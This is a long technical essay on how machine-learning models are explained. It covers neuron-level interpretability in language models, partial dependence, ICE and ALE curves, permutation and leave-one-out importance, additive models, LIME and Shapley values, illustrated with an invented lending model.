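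Shone and Dunlap tested this for Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed vector. The researchers looked at which concepts that vector adds, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. Its output is the same in both cases, although it looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by the questions that activate it.

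This is a different measurement from Cammarata's, so the 1% and the 90% do not directly confirm each other. Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the J-lens, which averages a model's gradients over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and they have since built an improved version of the J-lens. Still, two quite different methods suggest that neurons in current language models are much more readable than researchers believed in 2022.

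In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) added experiments on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in its experts (groups of neurons that the model uses selectively), and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

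In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

### Why a readable neuron is not an input's effect

Suppose a loan network contains a perfectly readable neuron for debt that is high relative to income:

s = debt − 0.5 × income

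with both amounts in thousands of euros. The neuron outputs max(0, s), and the network adds 0.02 times that output to the risk score. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 has s = 5, which adds 0.1 to the score. An extra thousand euros of income would lower the score by 0.01. For an applicant with the same debt and an income of 60, the neuron is off and extra income changes nothing.

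Even for the first applicant, each extra thousand of income lowers the score by 0.01 only until income reaches 40, when the neuron switches off. Doubling the income to 60 would therefore lower the score by 0.1, not 0.3. Income probably also feeds many other neurons, some of which may raise the score, so we would have to combine the effects of all these neurons to learn what income does to the prediction.

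Even when each neuron in a language model is readable, so many can combine that no one could follow the calculation by reading them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active for every token (a word or part of a word) to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

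Neurons are useful for other purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to steer models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Anyone who wants to know or change how a model reaches an answer has good reason to examine its internals.

The models with weights (2, 3) and (200, 0.03) make the same prediction for every input, so they must receive the same explanation, and the same is true of the two loan trees. An input's contribution must therefore be defined by the predictions that f returns for different inputs, not by the parameters that produce them. A program may still use the parameters to calculate contributions faster, as long as any other parameters that produce the same predictions would give the same answer.

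One simple way to define an input's effect is to change that input, keep the others fixed and compare the two predictions. If the model computes x₁ × x₂, the effect of changing x₁ depends on the fixed value of x₂, so the definition must specify that value too.

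## Varying one input: effect curves and shuffling

The real cases in a dataset supply natural values at which to hold the other inputs. For each case, a program sets input j to a chosen value v, leaves the rest alone and records the prediction. Repeating this for a range of values gives one curve per case:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(case i with input j set to v)

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Their average over all N cases is the partial dependence, which Friedman had introduced in the paper on gradient boosting:

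PD(v) = (1/N) × [ICE₁(v) + … + ICE_N(v)]

For example, the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses a random forest to predict how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. The partial dependence curve for temperature rises until about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and drops slightly around 30.

The invented lender's score is 0.2 + 0.5H. To find its partial dependence on income, we first set L to 1 for every applicant and leave their debts unchanged. Half have high debt and score 0.7, and the other half score 0.2, so the average is 0.45. Setting L to 0 gives the same average, so the curve is flat at 0.45. Yet the actual average score is 0.6 for applicants with low income and 0.3 for the others.

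The flat curve describes the model and the averages of 0.6 and 0.3 describe the data, but neither shows how a pay rise would affect real defaults.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which raising the input x₂ by one raises the outcome by 5 if x₃ is positive and lowers it by 5 if x₃ is negative. x₃ was equally likely to be positive or negative. They fitted boosted trees to these cases, and the partial dependence on x₂ was nearly flat, as if x₂ did not matter. The ICE curves showed two groups of lines, one rising and one falling.

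The same thing happened with real data on house prices in Boston. A random forest's partial dependence on the age of the homes in a neighbourhood was almost flat. But when Goldstein and colleagues coloured each ICE curve by the number of rooms, they found that the curves rose with age for neighbourhoods whose homes had many rooms and fell for those whose homes had few. ICE curves alone show that an effect varies, but not which other input it varies with, so an analyst has to try candidates or use a program that searches for subgroups with similar curves.

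If all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height, the input doesn't interact with other inputs in the model, at least over the cases and values plotted. The partial dependence curve then correctly describes the input's effect for every case.

### Impossible houses

A second problem with partial dependence is that it can use unrealistic combinations of inputs when the inputs are correlated. The chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* describes a model that predicts the value of a house from its living area and number of rooms. To compute the partial dependence at 30 square metres, the program sets every house's living area to that value, even for houses with ten rooms. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, from the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, calls such cases "absurd data points".

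Training does not penalise a model for strange predictions about houses that do not exist. In an example from the ALE chapter, a model returns x₁ + x₂, but returns 2 when x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3. The inputs are so strongly correlated that no real case falls in that region. If x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the partial dependence on x₁ jumps from 1.2 to about 1.55 as x₁ passes 0.7, even though the model's predictions for real cases do not jump.

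This can happen even when a model predicts held-out cases accurately. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, trained 50 neural networks on simulated data with two strongly correlated inputs and an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂² plus noise. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, because computing them required predictions for combinations of inputs far from any training data.

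One could average the predictions only over real cases with an area of about 30 square metres. This method, which also gave the figures of 0.6 and 0.3 for the loan applicants, mixes the effect of area with the effects of everything correlated with it. If the model used only the number of rooms, the curve for area would still rise, because larger houses have more rooms. Apley compares this to omitted variable bias in regression.

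### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), also uses only cases near each value, but it averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. It has four steps.

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals, usually with equal numbers of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with the input at the upper end of the interval and again with it at the lower end, leaving the other inputs alone. Subtract the second from the first.
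3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing v, and shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

As a formula, with zₖ for the upper end of interval k and nₖ for the number of cases in it,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, other inputs of case i) − f(zₖ₋₁, other inputs of case i)] − constant

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to v and the inner sum over the cases in interval k.

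At 30 square metres, the program takes the houses that really have about that area and compares their predicted values at 31 and 29. The number of rooms is the same in both predictions, so its effect cancels. No house's area has to change by more than the width of an interval. In Apley's experiment, the ALE curves were close to the true effects for all 50 networks. For the lender, ALE on income is flat, like partial dependence, because the two predictions are the same for everybody.

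ALE also requires less computation than partial dependence. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of intervals, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve, which is 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points. For both methods, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) found in simulations that using training data instead of held-out data introduced negligible bias, and that having more cases mattered more.

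But an ALE curve joins effects measured on different cases. Its left end describes small houses and its right end large ones, so the rise from 30 to 200 square metres does not show how the predicted value of any one house would change over that range. The averages can also hide opposite effects within an interval, and ALE has no ICE curves to reveal them. Using too many intervals makes the curve noisy, and using too few smooths away real detail.

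Interactions between correlated inputs are even harder to interpret. Suppose the model computes x₁ × x₂, and both inputs have a mean of zero and a positive correlation. The partial dependence on x₁ is flat at zero. The ALE curve is U-shaped, because the local effect of x₁ is x₂, which tends to have the same sign as x₁. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting either without looking at the interaction. When two inputs almost always move together, it may make more sense to vary both at once. The ALE chapter's rule of thumb is to use partial dependence if the two methods give similar curves, since it is simpler, and ALE if they differ.

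### Shuffling an input

Effect curves show how predictions change, but not how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. Breiman proposed measuring this in the paper on random forests. The analyst shuffles one column of the data at random, so that each case receives another case's value, and measures how much the error grows:

importance of input j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the original data

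The model stays the same. Suppose that the lender's scores equal the true default rates and that we measure error as the squared difference between score and outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Shuffling H gives half of the applicants the wrong debt status. Each of their scores is then off by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to their expected squared error. Averaged over all applicants, the increase is 0.125, which is the importance of debt. Shuffling L has no effect, so the importance of income is zero.

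Like partial dependence, shuffling creates impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in medical data produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five of the inputs had the same weight, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In both random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. In a linear model, the ranking matched the weights. The true function was the same each time, so the error came from the forests' and networks' predictions for combinations missing from the training data.

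The distortion can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with interactions to the Boston data that explained about 92% of the variation in held-out prices. Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every home would give a total error of only about 84. When they shuffled only the part of the input that the others do not predict, after a transformation that keeps its values within the observed range, its importance fell to 0.72. A second way of avoiding unrealistic cases gave 54, so the correction depends heavily on the method. The distortion was much smaller for their random forest.

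Shuffling can make an input appear important even when it is unrelated to the outcome. In an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), a linear model includes the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, although both inputs are independent of the outcome. The inputs are so strongly correlated that the two parts cancel in real cases. Shuffling either input breaks the correlation and makes the predictions worse, so both appear important. The model does depend on both inputs, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that they are related to the outcome.

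### Retraining without an input

A different approach is to delete the input, train a new model on the remaining inputs and compare the two models' errors on held-out cases. This is usually called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) or leave-one-feature-out. It creates no impossible cases, but it requires training a new model for each input.

If the lender deletes H, the best remaining model gives applicants a score of 0.6 or 0.3 based on income alone. The squared error rises by only 0.04, because income carries much of the information about debt. Shuffling H only among applicants with the same income gives a result in between.

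| Procedure | Importance of debt | Importance of income |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the input among all applicants | 0.125 | 0 |
| Shuffle it only among applicants who agree on the other input | 0.08 | 0 |
| Delete it and retrain | 0.04 | 0 |

The last figure is exactly half of the one above it because, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows, the two procedures measure the same quantity under squared error, apart from a factor of two. That quantity is what an input adds to the information in the others. Shuffling among all applicants instead measures how strongly this particular model relies on the input.

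The difference matters most when inputs duplicate each other. In the textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, temperature is one of the two most important inputs for predicting bicycle rentals. Adding an exact copy of the temperature column reduced the importance of both columns almost to zero, because the model can use one when the other is removed. Deleting one input at a time does not reveal that removing both would make the predictions worse. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing correlated inputs in pairs.

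*Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that no measure is perfect and suggests a variant of leave-one-out as the simplest and most reliable. This variant is a reasonable choice for studying relationships in the data, but it would be the wrong one for an auditor, because a bank that uses one model to refuse loans cannot explain the refusals by how another model would have performed.

### Models that consist of their curves

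Much of this difficulty disappears if the model has no interactions. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve:

f(x) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

To predict a probability, the model then converts the sum with a fixed function, as in logistic regression. Each curve can have any shape but depends on only one input. Income's contribution to an applicant's score is the height of the income curve at that applicant's income, minus the curve's average. Partial dependence and ALE both recover these curves exactly, up to a constant, when applied to the sum.

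Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine is a modern version. It uses small boosted trees that each use only one input, so the program can add up all the trees for income and draw the sum as a single curve. Analysts can also allow terms for chosen pairs of inputs, such as income and debt, and draw each as a coloured map. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that pair terms substantially improve accuracy while keeping the model interpretable. An interaction between three or more inputs is much harder to draw.

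### Should high-stakes decisions use black boxes at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design interpretable models for decisions in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, and what it leaves out may matter to the person concerned. For example, a flat partial dependence curve may correctly show that changing an input leaves the average prediction the same, even though the change affects the prediction for every applicant. Rudin also warns that explaining black boxes is likely to prolong their use in places where they do harm.

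*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It notes that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. This last point is hard to dismiss, because they can't know whether an interpretable model would be less accurate until they try to build one.

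*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that additive models predict less well when interactions among many inputs dominate, but that they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. If a drug is dangerous only for older patients who have kidney disease and take a certain other drug, a model without that interaction will misjudge the risk for some patients, even if its curves are easy to read.

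The evidence on tables of data is fairly favourable to Rudin, but less so than it was a few years ago. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) did best on the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome. On the 79 with a yes/no outcome, such as default, the ranking of methods was not stable, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) added black boxes, which the first comparison left out, and used datasets with numerical outcomes from the same collection. Explainable boosting machines had a better average rank than XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees,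 but some other black boxes ranked higher. Adding interactions among more than two inputs narrowed the gap.

The strongest competitors are now large pretrained networks. *TabAbax* (2026) lists such networks in the top four places on the TabArena benchmark in November 2026, which covered 99 methods and 51 datasets. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons with other methods, so matching XGBoost no longer means matching the best black box. But ranks and win rates do not show how large the differences are, or how many more defaults or illnesses a model would predict correctly. A lender can measure the difference by training an additive model and the best available black box on its own data. If the difference is small, as it often is, Rudin's argument seems decisive to me for a decision like a loan refusal.

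Even then, additive models with different curves can make the same predictions. Suppose that every extra room in a set of houses comes with 25 extra square metres. One model adds €2,000 per square metre and nothing per room. Another adds €1,000 per square metre and €25,000 per room. Their predictions are the same for every house in the data, but the curve for rooms is flat in the first model and steep in the second. Statisticians call this problem concurvity, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites work on it in models linking deaths to air pollution. A penalty on overlapping curves can make training settle on one version, but then the penalty, rather than the data, determines how much of the price is attributed to rooms.

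## Dividing one prediction among the inputs: LIME and Shapley values

A lender that keeps a black-box model still has to explain individual decisions. Partial dependence, ALE and shuffling average over many applicants. An ICE curve describes one applicant, but it varies only one input, so it cannot divide the score among all the inputs. LIME and the Shapley value are meant to do this. LIME fits a simple model near the case in question, and the Shapley value comes from game theory.

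### Fitting a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME needs only a model's predictions, so it works for any model.

1. Describe the case by components that a person can recognise and a program can switch off, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of perturbed copies, each with a random selection of components switched off, and record the model's prediction for each copy.
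3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Close copies count more.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, using at most K components. Ribeiro and colleagues select the components with the lasso and then estimate their coefficients by least squares. These coefficients are the explanation.

One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right for 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The accuracy test could not reveal this because the held-out messages had the same headers.

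The explanation depends on the width σ. Suppose a model's prediction is z³ − 3z, where z is an input's value minus this applicant's value. The prediction falls as z goes from −1 to 1 and rises outside that range. If the perturbed copies cover a wide range evenly, a width of 0.5 gives LIME's line a slope of about −2.6, and a width of 1 gives −1.5. A width of 2 gives +3, so the input seems to raise the prediction. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood, and the model does not determine which neighbourhood the applicant cares about. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of width among the assumptions that users of attribution methods rarely see.

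Random sampling adds another uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to it because distant copies get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook it. More copies would reduce this noise but would not settle the choice of σ. LIME also cannot explain behaviour that its components cannot express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches off will not show why.

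LIME's coefficients also need not add up to the change in the prediction that they are meant to explain. Suppose the earlier model x₁ × x₂ is explained at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and an input is switched off by setting it to zero. The prediction is 6 with both inputs on and 0 otherwise. If each input switched off halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting linear model gives each input a coefficient of 4. The coefficients sum to 8, but switching both inputs on raises the prediction by only 6.

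### Averaging over all orders

In the early 1950s, the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley studied how a team should share a payout. Let v(S) be the payout that a group S could earn without the others. If the members join one at a time, the amount each adds to the payout depends on who has already joined. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add over all possible orders of joining.

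For a model, the members are inputs and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. In the product example, whichever input joins second adds the whole 6. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 3. For p inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one other input, and 1/3 when both others are already known.

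Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the best-known way of applying Shapley values to models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that LIME and several other methods also describe a prediction as a sum of one term per input, and that only Shapley values give such a sum certain desirable properties.

### What the axioms mean for a model

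The usual justification for the formula is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, called axioms. The axioms are easy to accept for a team, but the meaning of some of them is less obvious for a model.

Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the whole payout. For a model, this property is completeness, which requires the inputs' shares to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, even when that difference comes from an interaction and belongs to no single input.

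Symmetry means that two members who add the same amount to every group get equal shares. The inputs of x₁ + x₂ can still get different scores when their values are equal. Suppose the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2, with x₁ equal to 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ in 10%. When both are 2, x₁ gets 0.1 and x₂ gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example of this kind as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that an unusual value should get more of the credit for an unusual prediction. That seems right as long as the baseline is the average prediction.

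Under the dummy axiom, a member who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. An input that the model ignores should therefore score zero, but whether it does depends on how one defines v.

Additivity requires a member's share of two combined payouts to equal the sum of their shares of each. For models, an input's score for the sum of two models must equal the sum of its scores for each, so a program can explain a tree ensemble one tree at a time. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that describes this axiom as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Without it, the other axioms would also allow the total to be divided equally among all inputs that are not dummies.

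Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would be absurd for a linear model, but they point out that Shapley values exactly follow it when a model multiplies independent inputs with means of zero. If the inputs are 10 and 0.3, the prediction is 3 and each input gets 1.5. Equal credit is defensible because the average prediction is zero until both values are known. But the equal scores don't show that raising the smaller input by 0.1 would add 1 to the prediction, while raising the larger one by 0.1 would add only 0.03.

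All four axioms concern v, but the model alone does not determine v. Someone has to decide what the prediction would be if an input were unknown. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that there are many ways to do this, each with its own unique answer, which makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

### Removing an input

Most models cannot make a prediction with an input missing. One solution is to train a separate model for every set of inputs, but this is expensive and describes models that the lender does not use. Another is to replace missing inputs with the values of one reference case, which Sundararajan and Najmi recommend. More often, analysts average over many possible values, in one of two ways:

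- Marginal removal keeps the known inputs and fills in the others from randomly chosen cases, whether or not the combination is realistic.
- Conditional removal averages the predictions only over cases that share the known values.

The two agree if the inputs are independent. In the invented lender's data, low income (L) and high debt (H) are not independent because they usually occur together. An applicant with both has a score of 0.7, and the average score is 0.45, so the contributions of L and H must add up to 0.25.

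| Known about the applicant | v with marginal removal | v with conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Low income | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| High debt | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With marginal removal, learning the income never changes the expected score, so L gets 0 and H gets 0.25. With conditional removal, learning the low income first raises the expected score by 0.15, and learning it second adds nothing. L therefore gets (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075, and H gets (0.25 + 0.1)/2 = 0.175.

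Conditional removal can also exaggerate the contribution of the input the model does use. An applicant with low income but low debt has a score of 0.2, which is 0.25 below average. Low income again gets 0.075, so low debt has to get −0.325 for the two to sum to −0.25.

### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but mostly computed it with marginal removal, an approximation that assumes independent inputs. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should have been defined with marginal removal in the first place. They distinguished the real quantities from the numbers entered into a program. Real income and real debt may influence each other, but anyone can type a different income into the lender's program and leave the debt unchanged. Marginal removal describes what happens to the output on average when someone does this.

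Their simplest example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, in data where the two are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Conditional removal attributes half of this difference to x₂, so a regulator might wrongly conclude that the model uses x₂.

Conditional removal is also hard to compute. It requires a separate estimate of how the unknown inputs are distributed for each set of known inputs, and the data rarely contain enough matching cases. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso on ten measurements of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the measurements, but conditional removal gave the other seven non-zero scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data ensures that no two patients share an exact value for any input. The first input to become known then identifies the patient and gets the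 whole difference, so all ten inputs get identical scores. Matching patients approximately avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

Kumar and colleagues add that the results depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the lender's file contains a second, identical income column, which the model also ignores. Conditional removal then gives 0.05 to each income column and 0.15 to debt, so income's total share rises from 0.075 to 0.1 although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Marginal removal gives both income columns zero and leaves debt at 0.25.

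However, marginal removal creates unrealistic cases, as partial dependence and shuffling do. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ = x₁ × x₂. If x₃ is taken from another case, it will almost certainly not equal x₁ × x₂. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

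Chen and colleagues tested their view that the choice should depend on the purpose. For the lending case, they fitted a logistic regression to loans from the company LendingClub and ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, one at a time in order of rank. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But the test almost guarantees this result, because in a linear model an input's marginal score is exactly how much the prediction changes when that input is set to its average.

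For the biologist's side, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When genes are correlated, a lasso may choose the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit over the correlated group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40. An elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, can also spread the credit, so part of the advantage came from correcting the lasso's tendency to pick single genes from correlated groups.

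Conditional scores might also help detect discrimination by proxy. In a linear model of five-year mortality that left out body mass index, Chen and colleagues found that conditional removal still gave this input some importance, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. In the loan example, the 0.075 likewise indicates that applicants with low income tend to get worse scores, but the average scores of 0.6 and 0.3 show this more plainly, without a Shapley value. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about just checking correlations.

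Marginal removal therefore seems the better default for explaining a particular model's decision, provided that somebody checks how unrealistic the combined cases are. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that marginal removal dominates recent research and the most popular software. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option based on causal relations among the inputs.

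### Scores that are easy to misread

The results can still be surprising when the inputs are independent and both ways of removing an input give the same answer. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has a guarantor. Applicants without one have a 50% chance of approval if they have a higher income and no chance if they have a low income. Half of the applicants have a guarantor and half have a higher income, independently of each other, so the average chance of approval is 62.5%.

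An applicant with both has a 100% chance of approval, 37.5 percentage points above average. The Shapley values attribute 31.25 of those points to the guarantor and 6.25 to the income, even though this applicant would have been approved at any income.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases of this kind, and others where a relevant input gets zero, and concludes that the scores will mislead decision makers. The 6.25 points correctly help explain why this applicant's chance is 100% instead of 62.5%, because a higher income helps applicants on average, but they would mislead someone who wants to know whether the income made a difference to this decision.

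A positive score also does not mean that increasing the input would raise the prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 2 − (x − 1)² from a single input x, with an average prediction of 0. When x = 1, the prediction is 2, the highest possible, and x gets a score of +2, but any change to x would lower the prediction.

### Estimating the values

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of inputs, and p inputs have 2ᵖ sets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. If marginal removal fills in missing values from 100 background cases, explaining the prediction for one applicant with 20 inputs takes about 100 million predictions. Some kinds of model have faster algorithms. For example, TreeSHAP computes the values for tree ensembles, and DeepSHAP approximates them for neural networks. For other models, analysts have to estimate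 the values from a sample of the sets.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to add the inputs in many random orders and average how much each one changes the prediction. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP usually needs fewer predictions because it estimates all the values together, with a regression much like LIME's.

1. Draw a sample of sets S.
2. Estimate v(S) for each by keeping the inputs in S and filling in the others from background cases.
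3. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from which inputs are in S. Force it to match v exactly when no inputs are known and when all are known, and give every other set of s inputs the weight

(p − 1) / [ C(p, s) × s × (p − s) ]

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

With four inputs, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has 0.125. LIME's weights keep falling as more inputs are removed, but these weights rise again for the smallest sets, where an input's own contribution is easiest to see. In the product example, the fitted model must go from 0 to 6, so the two coefficients must sum to 6. Because v is 0 when only one input is known, the best fit makes both coefficients as small as possible, which gives 3 and 3 instead of LIME's 4 and 4. For any model, including one with many interactions, the coefficients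 are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every possible set, and estimates of them if it includes only a sample.

Recent methods get better estimates from the same number of predictions, mainly by choosing the sets more carefully. Leverage SHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), draws a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, then draws a set of that size. To guarantee a given accuracy, it needs a number of sets that grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computed exact values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible, and used them to confirm that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP.

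Many estimators also sample sets in pairs, each set with its complement (all the other inputs). Researchers knew that this helped, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gave the first general explanation. If v had the same value for every set as for its complement, whatever an input added when it joined one set, it would subtract when it joined the set of all the remaining inputs. The Shapley formula weights these two cases equally, so every Shapley value would be zero. Shapley values therefore depend only on the difference between v(S) and the value of v for the complement of S, and pairing isolates that difference.

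Their estimator, OddSHAP, models only this difference and includes the most important interactions. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 evaluations of v per input. On a task with 101 inputs, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for averaging over random orders. OddSHAP had the best average rank, although RegressionMSR was more accurate on two tasks.

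These methods fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to choose the sets that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. An earlier version of this idea could take hours or days to make these choices, and *ShapleyOG* makes them up to 1,634 times faster. In the paper's experiments, it beat the fixed schemes in the same total time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For a model that takes microseconds per evaluation, evaluating more sets with a fixed scheme may still be better.

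A better estimator only gets closer to the values defined by v. If the removal method makes unrealistic combinations of inputs, the scores will be more precise but will still depend on those combinations.

### Reporting interactions separately

The models x₁ × x₂ and 1.5x₁ + x₂ both predict 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and 0 when both inputs are zero. Each input's Shapley value is 3 in both models. But setting x₁ to zero would lower the first model's prediction by 6 and the second's by 3.

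An interaction index separates the two. For a pair of inputs, it compares the effect of learning both with the sum of the effects of learning each alone. With only two inputs this is

v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither)

which is 6 for the product and 0 for the sum. With more inputs, the Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all sets of the other inputs, with weights like those in the Shapley formula.

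Shapley values merge these joint effects into the scores of individual inputs. The function v can be written as a sum of terms, one for each input and one for each group of inputs. A group's term is the value of v for that group minus the terms of all the single inputs and smaller groups within it. The Shapley value divides each group's term equally among its members. For the product, the two single-input terms are zero and the joint term is 6, so each input gets a score of 3. Reporting the terms separately would show which effects are joint, but 20 inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a readable explanation can include only the largest terms.

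The index also depends on how inputs are removed. The loan score, 0.2 + 0.5H, has no interaction, and with marginal removal the index is 0.7 − 0.45 − 0.7 + 0.45 = 0. With conditional removal it is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.45 = −0.15. This is negative because low income and high debt partly convey the same information, so learning both raises the expected score by less than the sum of the increases from learning each alone. A reader could easily mistake this overlap in the data for an interaction in the model.

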